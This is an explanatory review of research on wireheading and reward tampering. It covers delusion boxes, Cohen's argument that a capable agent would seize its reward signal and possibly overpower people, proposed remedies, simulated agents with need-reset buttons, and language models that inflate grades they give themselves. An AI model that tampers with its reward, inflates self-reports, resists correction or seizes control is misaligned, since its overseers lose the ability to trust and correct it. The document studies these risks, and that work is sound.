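The reinforcement-learning agent's reward lies between 0 and 1, so once it is sure the box exists, it uses the box to set its reward to 1. If it is unsure, it will use the box by the time the probability it assigns to the box existing passes 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without using the box. For r = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71. The agent would probably switch sooner, because the calculation assumes that if there were no box, honest work would earn the full reward of 1 and trying to use the box would earn nothing.

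The goal-seeking agent halves the value of success for each step it has to wait. If it could fake an observation of the goal in two steps but needed five to reach the goal itself, the false success would be worth 0.25 and the real one about 0.03. The agent is vulnerable to this kind of self-deception because its designers defined its goal in terms of what it observes.

The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for the box because it wrote the box's program and so learns nothing about the world from the output. Ring and Orseau concluded that this kind of agent might be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Hibbard replied in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the agent's goal is too specialised to help people building agents for other purposes. An agent that cared only about knowledge would also have no reason to do what people wanted, and might experiment on them to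 learn more.

Ring and Orseau also compared the agents with human drug users. The reinforcement-learning agent changes only its reward reading, so unlike a drug user it can still see and reason as well as before. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace their observations and can no longer perceive the world, which is closer to what happens to people on drugs.

In the second half of the paper, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box already has the maximum reward, so it can only lose by being changed. Ring and Orseau considered a simple case in which the only possible replacement was a "simpleton" program that set the reward to 0. The best policy was the same as for an agent whose only aim was to keep its original code. The prediction-seeking agent faces a harder choice, because it has to watch for threats to its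 code but makes prediction errors whenever it looks.

*Model-based Utility Functions* points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments about the box, though written formally, are not complete proofs. The survival result also assumes an agent that already knows its environment. But it is hard to dispute the central point that a reinforcement-learning agent that maximises the reward it observes will set that observation to the maximum if it can do so without any loss.

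### How patience affects the choice

An agent would usually have to give up some reward to take a real shortcut. Suppose its task gives a reward of 0.6 per step forever. It could instead spend five steps without reward getting to a delusion box, which would then give a reward of 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of γ, the task is worth 0.6/(1 − γ) and the box is worth γ^5/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Value of task | Value of box |
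|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.95 | 12.0 | 15.5 |
| 0.99 | 60.0 | 95.1 |

The agent should go to the box if its discount factor γ is above about 0.903. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent instead counts every reward equally up to a fixed horizon, and it would go to the box if that horizon were at least 13 steps.

Patience therefore makes this kind of wireheading more likely, whereas people usually blame addiction on impatience. The difference comes from whether the agent loses reward before or after it takes the shortcut. Suppose a drug is available at once and gives a reward of 1 per step for five steps, but prevents the agent from earning any reward afterwards. With γ = 0.8, the drug is worth about 3.4 and the task 3, so the agent takes the drug. With γ = 0.95, the drug is worth about 4.5 and the task 12, so the agent refuses it.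 Making an agent more patient could protect it from a shortcut that does its harm later, but would make it more willing to work towards one that takes time to set up.

### Can an agent tell the goal from the message?

The delusion box is part of the agent's world from the start, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a capable agent would find its own way to tamper with its reward while trying to work out what the reward was for.

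"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, which removes the usual problem of a badly written reward. But the agent can explain its past rewards as matching either the number on the box or the number the camera saw. Both explanations fit equally well until something comes between the box and the camera.

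The agent can test the two explanations by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, so it will reject the first explanation and start to maximise what the camera sees. No observation could have led it to reject the second, because anything people tell the agent about its goal reaches it as a message, and the message itself might be the goal.

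In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it looks for information that is worth the cost.
3. It does not begin with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
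4. Testing the explanations costs it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it secure control of its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

If all six hold, the agent will test the explanations and then protect the camera. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, describes how the agent could always use more energy to guard against asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, and might leave people with too little to survive on. A pure reward maximiser would use the energy even for a tiny benefit, since it has no other use for it. Cohen gives the example of raising its chance of getting the maximum reward for a million years from 0.999999 to 0.9999999.

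### Where the assumptions could fail

The first assumption is doubtful for agents with narrow tasks, since a program can become good at one game without modelling why it gets points. Cohen answers that many valuable jobs require an agent to learn new goals as it works. He compares this to playing a long series of unfamiliar video games, where a good player has to find out what counts as success in each one.

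Cohen himself has designed an agent that is an exception to the second assumption. This "pessimistic" agent considers several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst outcome. If the agent considers enough models, at least one will predict a poor result from any radically new action, such as covering the camera, so the agent will leave the camera alone. The same caution could stop it from trying useful new actions.

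The third assumption fails for a chess program. The explanation that winning produces reward is much simpler than one involving a planet, a computer and a record of the result, so the program would have no reason to spend time on the more complex explanation. An agent that works in the world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so it needs little extra effort to consider that its reward comes from a camera.

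Designers might try to create the right bias by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to show that the resulting reward doesn't count. Cohen replies that the agent could conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. But he thinks repeated steps like this might eventually make the unwanted explanation too complicated for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to look into it.

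Whether the agent should run a test depends on how probable it considers the explanation and how much it values future reward. Suppose running a test means giving up one step's reward of 0.6, and that if the camera explanation is right, the agent can raise its reward from 0.6 to 1 on every later step. If the agent gives that explanation a probability of 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the expected gain is about 4, so the agent should run the test. If γ is 0.8, the expected gain is only 0.16, so it should not. With γ at 0.99 and a probability of 0.001, the expected gain is 0.04, which is also too little. A short horizon or a strong enough bias against the camera explanation can therefore block the argument.

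A short horizon may be hard to build. Cohen warns that an agent maximising only the next hour's reward might break the clock that marks the end of the hour. To prevent this, he suggests putting the agent in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent could affect the world only through text shown to the operator, and it would maximise only the rewards it received before the door opened. The fifth assumption might then fail, because the agent could not gain lasting control from inside the room. The operator would have to carry any useful results out, which would limit what the agent could do for anyone else.

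The interviewers also question whether an agent could take over, since large groups of people have tried to conquer the world and failed. Several AI systems might also keep one another in check. Cohen replies that AI guardians would be reward maximisers too, so a more capable agent could offer them all permanent maximum reward in exchange for not interfering. This reply assumes that the guardians would trust the offer and have no goals beyond their own reward, which is part of what the argument is meant to establish.

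Another problem is that the paper test changes the agent's goal only if the agent defines its goal as whatever predicts the reward it receives. An agent that treated reward as evidence about its goal could instead conclude that the piece of paper had made the reward inaccurate. Similarly, a person who leans on the sink while standing on a bathroom scale sees a lower number but concludes that the scale is wrong, not that they have lost weight. Several proposed remedies therefore change how an agent uses its reward.

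### Judging the world instead of the signal

*Model-based Utility Functions* proposes that an agent should use its observations to learn a model of the world and judge outcomes by what that model implies. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight in the kitchen. He can't hear them, so he believes they are resting, and that belief, rather than anything he sees, makes him content. If he cared about the dogs in this way, a device that showed him happy dogs would not appeal to him, because his model would imply that the real dogs might be going hungry.

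The method depends on the model being accurate. Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model would fail in simpler ways first. For example, someone who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot himself. This is a fair answer for large errors, but an agent could tell pistols from hair dryers and still be wrong about the one thing its goal refers to. Designers would also have to find that thing in the model, which is easy if they wrote the model but much harder if a neural network learned it and nothing inside is labelled, for example, "dog".

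Everitt and Hutter's *value reinforcement learning* (2016) doesn't require designers to specify the goal exactly. The agent starts with a range of possible goals and treats reward as evidence about which one its human supervisor has. By itself, this doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose an agent thinks its supervisor is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and expects a reward of 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one. If it jammed its reward sensor at 1, served tea and trusted the reading, it would become certain that tea was right.

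Everitt and Hutter therefore limit the agent to actions for which the reward it expects its sensor to report matches the reward implied by its beliefs about the supervisor. If it serves tea without jamming the sensor, both predictions give a reward of 1 half the time. If it jams the sensor first, it expects the sensor to report 1 every time, but still expects the supervisor to be pleased only half the time. The rule excludes jamming the sensor without anyone having to forbid it explicitly. But it can't exclude tampering that the agent fails to foresee, and the right goal has to be among those the designers included.

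Everitt's later work with Hutter and others uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a reason to influence something if arrows lead from its action to that thing and from there to the reward it tries to maximise. For an ordinary reward maximiser, one such path runs through the reward function, because changing the function changes later rewards.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, explain how to remove that path. The agent judges every possible future by its current reward function, even if the function would have changed by then. In the earlier grid of rocks and diamonds, flipping the value of rocks would not help the agent, because its current function would still penalise every rock in the goal area. It does best by pushing in only the diamonds and leaving the tile alone. Tomasik's parent refuses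 the experience machine by the same reasoning.

This protects the reward function but not the readings that go into it, so an agent might still cover its camera. Everitt and colleagues address that with a separate design principle, under which the agent bases reward on its beliefs about the world, much as Hibbard proposed. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function may also resist people who want to correct the function, because the corrected agent would pursue something else. Planning as though the function will never change removes that reason to resist, but the agent's plans may then be poor when people do change it.

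All these remedies change what an agent calculates when it plans. They are harder to apply to a model-free learner, because any altered reward it happens to receive will reinforce the action that produced it.

### Does training produce agents that seek reward?

Turner objected in 2022 that training with reward doesn't usually produce an agent whose goal is reward. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever processes in the robot led to the action, and those mostly concern rubbish and bins. Later the robot may learn that pressing the button changes its behaviour. It will use the goals it already has to judge whether to seize the button, and will see that pressing it constantly would leave the rubbish on the floor.

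Turner compares this with people's attitude to drugs. Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods eventually find the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume that the learner tries every option many times. If the proofs applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine more rewarding than any other available option would eventually travel across the world to get it. But people can foresee what heroin would do to them and decline to try it, so the drug never reinforces its own use.

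He acknowledges that his argument mainly concerns model-free methods, and he agrees that AIXI would wirehead. A robot that hit the button by accident early in training would learn to press it again, so he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do, a protection Olds's rats did not have.

When Hear This Idea's interviewers put the objection to Cohen, he doubted that a system could become far better than people at getting reward without trying to get it. He says that an agent that succeeds at a new video game has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and that it could tamper with that observation. This seems right for an agent that has to discover its goals. But an agent can pay attention to a score without wanting to raise it by any means available, just as a keen player may want a high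 score but have no interest in cheating to get one.

The two also disagree about evolution. Turner argues that natural selection did not make having descendants people's main goal, so selecting agents for high reward need not make them pursue reward. Cohen replies that evolution has not had time to adapt people to new situations such as the existence of sperm banks. A training method with a model of the world, however, could test an agent in imagined new situations and correct it before it met them in reality. That would remove some of the differences between what an agent pursues and what its trainers reward, but only if the model included the relevant situations.

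Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might resemble the brain, describes a kind of agent that might or might not wirehead. The agent uses a learned value function to evaluate the plans it thinks of. If that function predicted future reward perfectly, the agent would almost certainly try to wirehead, because it would recognise tampering with its reward as the most rewarding plan. But the function comes from experience and is only an approximation. Similarly, a person who has never taken heroin judges the idea of taking it by values learned from other things, such as health and family. After the first dose, the brain can attach value to the drug itself, and the idea may become much more attractive.

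On this account, a brain-like agent is most at risk if it has already experienced the shortcut, or if it has come to value reward for its own sake and knows how to get it. Making such an agent's value function more accurate could therefore make it more prone to wireheading. In *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor agrees that no special human mechanism is needed to explain why people care about the world, and thinks that the same thing determines whether people and reinforcement learners wirehead.

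*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the dispute. It notes that the writer Gwern Branwen disagrees with Turner and thinks a broad range of learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner qualified his essay in 2025. He had not realised in 2022 that a language model might already have thoughts about reward, from all the human text it read before reinforcement learning, and that training could strengthen them. He now considers this an empirical question.

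AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* considers what goals training might produce and notes that the goals the designers intended would also earn high reward, so you can't tell from a good training score which goal an agent has. The forecast also allows for mixtures, including agents that pursue different goals in different circumstances. Such an agent might do its job reliably for years and tamper with its reward only when it could do so safely.

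Training can fail even when solving the task is the best policy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents trained on a capped homeostatic reward with proximal policy optimisation, a common model-free method that Turner's argument covers. In both tasks, the agents ended up relieving their needs without solving the task, although solving it was the best policy at every setting tested. This is consistent with Turner's view, since he expects training to strengthen a shortcut that an agent has already used. However, working out the best policy would not have predicted the failure, because the agents never learned that policy.

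## Simulated agents given a drug or a reward button

Simulations can show what agents do when they learn by trial and error instead of planning perfectly. In most such experiments, the drug or button gives more reward than the task, so choosing it is consistent with the agent's reward function. An experiment is more informative if the drug or button gives less reward than the task and the agent still fails to do the task.

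### A drug in the game of Snake

In the computer game Snake, a player steers a snake around a grid to eat seeds. Each seed makes the snake one cell longer, and the game ends when the snake hits a wall or itself. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir added a second item, called a drug. The drug gives k times as much reward as a seed but lengthens the snake by u cells instead of one, which makes later moves harder. Their agent used Q-learning, a model-free method that stores a value for each action in each state.

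The paper treats a choice as addictive if it pays more now but leads to a worse future. Suppose the snake can eat either a drug or a seed on its next move, and a seed pays r. It will prefer the drug if

kr + γV(after drug) > r + γV(after seed)

The drug is certain to win if its extra immediate reward, (k − 1)r, is larger than anything the snake could lose later, which is at most γV(after seed). A snake of starting length L on an n × n grid can eat no more than n² − L seeds before it fills the grid, so V(after seed) can't be more than (n² − L)r. This gives a condition that guarantees addiction:

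(k − 1)/γ > n² − L

The paper also requires k/u to be less than 1, so that the drug yields less than a seed for each cell it adds. Otherwise, eating drugs might not lower the final score.

The experiments used an 8 by 8 grid, a starting length of 4 and γ = 0.9, so the right-hand side is 64 − 4 = 60.

| Experiment | k | u | (k − 1)/γ | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug pays nothing and adds no length | 0 | 0 | below 0 | more than 60 |
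| Small drug reward | 1.5 | 4 | 0.6 | more than 60 |
| Large drug reward | 6 | 8 | 5.6 | more than 60 |

According to the paper, the third experiment satisfies both conditions, but it is far from meeting the first, which would require k to be above 55. The second condition would then require u to be above 55 as well, so a single drug would stretch the snake over at least 60 of the 64 cells. The experiments therefore don't test the condition derived in the paper.

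The drug may still have been the better choice for this agent, because the condition ignores the discounting of future seeds and so is stricter than it needs to be. With γ = 0.9, eating a seed every five moves forever is worth only about 1.6 seeds now, while the drug in the third experiment immediately gives a reward worth five seeds more than a seed's. An agent that discounts this heavily therefore loses little by taking the drug.

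The experimenters repeated the training 20 times for each version and then tested the agents 100 times. Agents whose drug did nothing scored highest. The other two groups settled at lower scores and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not statistically significant. A snake that ate whatever lay nearest would show much the same pattern. The lower scores don't show a preference for the drug either, since growing by four or eight cells at a time makes the game harder. The paper suggests that the agents had settled on a mediocre strategy and that more exploration might have fixed it.

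The paper draws on Redish's model of addiction, in which a drug causes a dopamine surge that learning can't cancel. The paper's simulated drug is instead a large ordinary reward that the agent can learn to predict, so in that respect it is more like rich food than cocaine.

### Changing the dose

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a similar drug at several strengths. An agent could reach a goal that gave a reward once, or visit a drug tile on the opposite side of the grid that gave a small bonus each time. Prasad trained ten agents at each of four bonus sizes using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model-free method used in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. The agents spent almost no time on the drug tile at the two smallest sizes, but 50 and 76 per cent of their time there at the two largest. Their behaviour changed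 at a bonus of about 0.05, above which they gave up the goal entirely.

This threshold is expected when a bonus never shrinks. If a goal gives a reward of 1, a bonus of 0.05 per visit adds up to the same amount after 20 visits, and each later visit adds more. Prasad accepts that such results only confirm that the manipulation works, because the experimenter has written the incentive into the reward. The same paper describes a bonus for repeatedly checking a location. With a constant bonus, agents either ignored it or got stuck in an endless loop. When the bonus halved with each visit, they checked a limited number of times.

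After the experimenter removed the bonus, the agents stopped seeking the drug, whereas people often relapse months after their last dose. But agents that had learned to avoid a threat kept avoiding it after the penalty was gone, and recovered only when the experimenter gradually exposed them to it. This is probably because an agent at the drug tile immediately learns that the bonus is gone, while an agent that stays away from a threat never learns that it has become safe. The simulated drug seems to have no effects that further learning can't correct, unlike real drugs, which Robinson and Berridge describe as causing lasting sensitisation.

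### An altered sensor and a television

The wireheading tile in *AIXIjs* lets an agent directly alter its reward reading. The agent, which plans six steps ahead, first searches the grid for a tile that dispenses ordinary reward. As soon as the wireheading tile is within six steps, the agent abandons the search and goes straight to it. Every action then brings the same enormous reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another and does nothing useful.

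This matches the prediction that wireheaded machines will become passive. But nothing in the grid can switch the agent off or restore its sensors, so the demonstration can't show whether the agent would protect its reward.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents that predicted what they would observe after each action and received more reward for larger errors. These errors serve as the reward R and differ from the reward prediction error δ because they concern observations rather than reward. As an agent learns to predict a familiar place, the reward there fades, which pushes the agent towards places it hasn't seen. Although game points weren't part of its reward, one version of the agent scored higher than a randomly acting one in 75 per cent of the Atari games tested.

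Burda and colleagues then put agents in a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Agents that received only this reward never found the room, but agents that also had the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Next, the experimenters added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel, so an agent could produce unpredictable pictures at any time. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

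The television resembles Redish's surge more than the drug in Snake does, because more experience doesn't make the next channel easier to predict and so doesn't reduce the reward. The resemblance is limited because an agent can still learn the television's average reward, so the television's value levels off, unlike that of Redish's drug.

The remedies change what counts as interesting. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes an early proposal to reward prediction errors only if they shrink over time, which errors in predicting random pictures never do. Another method ignores whatever the agent can't influence, which works for a television that changes by itself but fails if the agent has the remote control. In *AIXIjs*, two agents that sought unpredictable observations got stuck on a source of noise, while an agent that sought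 to change its own beliefs explored normally.

### Rewards with a limit

The drug tile and the television both offer reward that never runs out. Homeostatic reward, which pays for reducing a need, seems safer because an agent can't relieve more need than it has. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, call the distance from the body's set points the *drive*, D, so the reward for a step is the fall in drive:

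R = D(before) − D(after)

A step that increases a need therefore has a negative reward. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with walking over hills, where height stands for drive. If early and late steps count equally, the ups and downs cancel, so the total reward depends only on the heights at the start and the end. If later steps count for less, the best route gets to low ground quickly and stays there. They prove that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted needs.

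They developed this as a theory of animal behaviour, but researchers also use it to build artificial agents. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), for example, agents observe their own internal condition and their surroundings. In one version of the experiment, they also observe a partner's internal condition.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

Chase Metoyer of Northeastern University tested whether a limited reward protects an agent from wireheading. In the main task of *Satisfied, Not Solving*, an agent in a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It sees only a 7 by 7 area in front of it. It receives a reward between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, and the reward is larger if it arrives sooner.

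The agent also has three needs: to explore, to pick something up and to open a door. Each starts at 0.5 and rises a little with every step, up to a maximum of 1. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, while picking up the key or opening the door brings the matching need to zero. The drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the agent earns reward whenever the drive falls. The needs are meant to guide the agent to the goal, because meeting them takes it most of the way there.

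One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In half of the main comparison, Metoyer turned it into a button that reset all three needs to zero. Everitt and colleagues would call this tampering with an input to the reward function. The table shows how many of 20 agents learned each task. "Normalised" means the training method rescaled its learning signals within each batch of experience, a common setting in PPO.

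| Task and growth of needs per step | Without button | With button |
|---|---|---|
| Door and key, 1/160, normalised | 20 | 1 |
| Door and key, 1/160, not normalised | 20 | 0 |
| Door and key, 1/40, normalised | 11 | 1 |
| Door and key, 1/40, not normalised | 20 | 0 |
| Second task, 1/160, normalised | 20 | 0 |

In total, 71 of 80 agents learned the door-and-key task without the button, but only 2 of 80 learned it with the button. In the second task, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Adding the button reduced the number of successes from 20 to none.

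### Why abandoning the task is not the best policy

The failure would be unsurprising if pressing the button paid more than the task, but it doesn't. Let D₀ be the drive at the start of an episode and D_T the drive at the end. Ignoring discounting, the total reward from relieving needs is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Every intermediate drive appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel, leaving D₀ minus the final drive. The three needs each start at 0.5, so D₀ is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The final drive can't be below zero, so no sequence of actions can earn more than 0.75 from relief. Discounting can only lower the total, because each intermediate drive is subtracted at a higher weight than it is added back. The argument still holds with the button, which only sets the drive to zero.

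Pressing the button in the first step earns the full 0.75 at once. If the agent then does nothing for 40 steps while each need grows by 1/160 per step, each need reaches 0.25 and the agent loses about 0.19 in total. A second press earns back the same 0.19. Every later press likewise recovers only what the agent has lost since the previous one.

An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75. The shortest solution to the door-and-key task takes a median of 17 steps, which earns about 0.98, or 0.83 after discounting at γ = 0.99. Even without any reward for relief, that is more than 0.75. Because needs also grow on the way to the goal, Metoyer replayed solutions on 200 layouts of each task. At the growth rates used with the button, an agent on the best route pressed it once or twice, then solved the task, and earned at least 1.46 on every layout.

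This differs from the delusion box, where taking over the reward is the best policy. Here solving the task earns far more reward than abandoning it, so the failure comes from the learning. The replay assumes the agent can see the whole grid, which it can't, but most of the agents without a button learned the task with the same limited view. An agent with the button could have behaved as they did and never pressed it.

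### What the agents did instead

The agents with the button didn't press it compulsively. In the normalised runs, trained agents pressed it on about 6 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly and 27 per cent when needs grew quickly, compared with 14 per cent for an agent choosing among the seven actions at random. Their other behaviour was close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent, and they usually ran out of time. Metoyer calls this wireheading, but also says more carefully that PPO fails to learn the task while the rate of pressing adjusts to how fast needs grow.

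The button also didn't displace a working skill in most of these agents. Nearly all of them reached the goal by chance, half within the first 27,344 of 2 million training steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before getting worse. Most of these agents never learned to value the goal, unlike an addict who neglects a family that used to matter to them.

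Metoyer offers an explanation that he did not test. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in 640 steps, which probably keeps its needs low and earns most of the 0.75. Training then mainly teaches it when to press, because it gets rewards often from pressing and rarely from the goal. Normalisation may make this worse because the frequent small rewards set the scale for the rare large one.

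The agents probably also fail for the simpler reason that the button removes most of the reward meant to lead them to the key and the door. At the start of an episode, picking up the key relieves a need of about 0.5 and gives a reward of about 0.25. If the agent pressed the button 20 steps earlier, that need has grown back to only 0.125 (at 1/160 per step), and picking up the key gives less than 0.02. Without normalisation, agents with only the task reward and no needs also failed every time, so losing this guidance is enough to explain the failures in that condition.

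With normalisation, 11 of 20 agents learned the task from the task reward alone, compared with 1 of 20 agents that had needs and a button. Agents did worse with a satisfaction signal they could reset than with no such signal.

### Charging for each press

In a further experiment, Metoyer subtracted a cost from the reward for every press, with needs growing at 1/160 per step.

| Cost per press | Agents that learned the task, out of 20 | Steps on which they pressed |
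|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

The penalty's effect makes sense because most presses yield little reward. Without a penalty, agents pressed the button about once every 16 steps. Over 16 steps, needs that start at zero grow enough for the next press to yield a reward of about 0.03. A penalty of 0.01 per press still leaves a net gain, but a penalty of 0.1 makes pressing at that rate a clear net loss. With the 0.1 penalty, all 20 agents learned the task, though they took longer than agents without a button, and 7 still pressed it at least once an episode on average.

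The button was also worth very little to an agent that could do the task. On a simplified grid, the best policy with a free button earned only 0.012 more than the best policy without one, because the key and the door relieve the same needs. Smokers and drug users also respond to price, but a small penalty was enough to deter these agents because they gained so little from each press. A larger or faster-growing need would presumably require a larger penalty.

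### Repeating a rewarded action

Some agents without a button got stuck in another way, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. This relieved one need while the other two stayed close to their maximum. It is reward hacking rather than wireheading, because the agents acted on the key and not directly on their needs. With normalisation, no agents did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The policy was bad by the agents' own reward, since their total relief over an episode was negative.

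The habit did not appear without normalisation, and in the second task it faded during training. A fixed bonus for each pick-up, with no limit on the total, had a much stronger effect. All 20 agents exploited it even without normalisation, picking up the key about 297 times an episode. The limit on homeostatic reward therefore seems to provide some protection, at least when the agent can't reset its needs.

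### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down most of his predictions before each round of training. The results supported 14 of the 23 hypotheses. He expected agents to keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and only about 3 of 20 to learn the task, but all 20 learned it. He expected key-dropping to persist in the second task, but it didn't. He also expected that, of the agents that found the goal and then failed, at least 20 per cent would have partly learned the task first, but only 9 per cent had.

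Early experience of a better reward did not protect Metoyer's agents from key-dropping, a result relevant to addiction. Metoyer had also thought that agents might develop the habit because they discovered it before they discovered the goal. But starting them in the room with the goal early in training made no difference, since 10 of 20 agents developed the habit with this help and 9 of 20 without it.

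The other failed predictions concerned details such as the effect of bonus size, a formula for predicting which agents would drop the key, and the idea that growing needs would make agents learn faster. Reporting them makes the paper more credible, although nobody else can confirm when he wrote the predictions down. The calculation that solving the task is better than abandoning it also came after the experiments.

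The main result comes from two small tasks and essentially one configuration of one learning method, PPO. PPO gives agents a small reward for acting unpredictably, which helps them explore. Metoyer did not test other sizes of this reward, which is an important gap because the agents with a button stayed nearly random, and a smaller reward might have changed the outcome. A software bug also prevented agents from earning anything for opening doors during the first episode in each of the 16 training copies of the grid.

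Metoyer says he makes no claim about evolved or learned rewards. He wrote the needs by hand, and an agent that neglects them loses reward but never dies. The experiments are good evidence that a limit on reward can remove the incentive to abandon a task without ensuring that an agent learns it, but they are not evidence about hunger or drug use in animals.

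## Language models that grade themselves, gamble or choose optimised stimuli

Metoyer's agents learned only from small grids, whereas a language model is first trained on a vast amount of human writing, including stories about gamblers, addicts and wireheads. It may therefore behave like an addict because it has learned how addicts behave, rather than because of any reward. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have let language models set their own reward, play a slot machine and choose inputs optimised to appeal to them.

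### Models that set their own reward

Africa and Ting begin with a proof. An agent's designers intend a reward, R*, that depends on the true state of the world, but the agent receives a reward, R̃, that depends only on what it observes. An honest action affects the observation only by changing the world, whereas a wireheading action, a_w, affects it directly. They assume that a_w is available in every state and always gives the highest possible reward, 1, and that honest actions give on average at most r_task, which is less than 1.

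Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. For every honest action a and every discount factor γ from 0 up to but not including 1,

Q(s, a_w) − Q(s, a) ≥ 1 − r_task > 0

The agent always gets a higher total reward by wireheading now than by working honestly now. If it wireheads at every step, it collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. If it works honestly for one step, it gets at most r_task now and γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, which is less by at least 1 − r_task. For example, if the reward for honest work is at most 0.2, an honest step lowers the total by at least 0.8.

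Patience makes no difference to this result, although it determined whether an agent would spend five steps getting to a delusion box. Here the shortcut is always within reach and does no later harm. Africa and Ting expect wireheading when three conditions hold:

1. The agent can influence how its reward is measured.
2. It keeps this influence from one round to the next.
3. Manipulating the measurement pays more than honest work for a sustained period.

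The lemma describes the best policy, so it can't show whether a model will learn to wirehead. To find out, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds at a time. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting scored the summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference text. Training made an output more likely if its reward was above a running average, and less likely if it was below.

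| Condition | Model grades its own answer? | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | True score |
| Honest | Yes | True score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition soon rose to about 0.95, while its summaries scored about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. In the Selfgrade condition, inflation was about 0.92 for summarisation and 0.20 for film reviews. In the Honest condition, where a high grade earned no reward, it was still about 0.55 for summarisation but near zero or negative for the other tasks.

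The Honest and Selfgrade models received the same prompts, so the difference of about 0.37 on summarisation shows the effect of using the grade as reward. Africa and Ting attribute the other 0.55 to overconfidence. Some of it may instead come from ROUGE, which can give a good summary a low score for using different words from the reference. Training in the Honest condition also did not teach accurate grading, because the reward ignored the grade.

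The experiment is a clear case of wireheading, because the model writes the number that becomes its reward. It doesn't show that the model wanted reward, or even understood the arrangement, since training would strengthen high grades either way. The model also didn't have to give up good summaries to get high grades, because it produced a summary and a grade in every round and its reward didn't depend on the summary. Mistral still scored 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

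These models had no incentive to inflate their grades once the grades no longer affected their reward. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still do so, for instance to influence whether people deploy it, but they did not test this.

### Models at a slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine. Four were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-3.5-Haiku) and two were open (LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B). The machine paid three times the stake 30 per cent of the time, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average. Stopping immediately would therefore have kept the most money on average.

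Every bet was $10 in half of the games, and the model chose a whole number of dollars from $5 to $100 in the other half. Each model played 1,600 games under each rule, spread over 32 prompts. Depending on the model, between 0 and 3.1 per cent of games with fixed bets ended in bankruptcy, compared with 5 to 72 per cent of games in which the model chose its bets. LLaMA had the largest increase, from 0.4 to 72.3 per cent.

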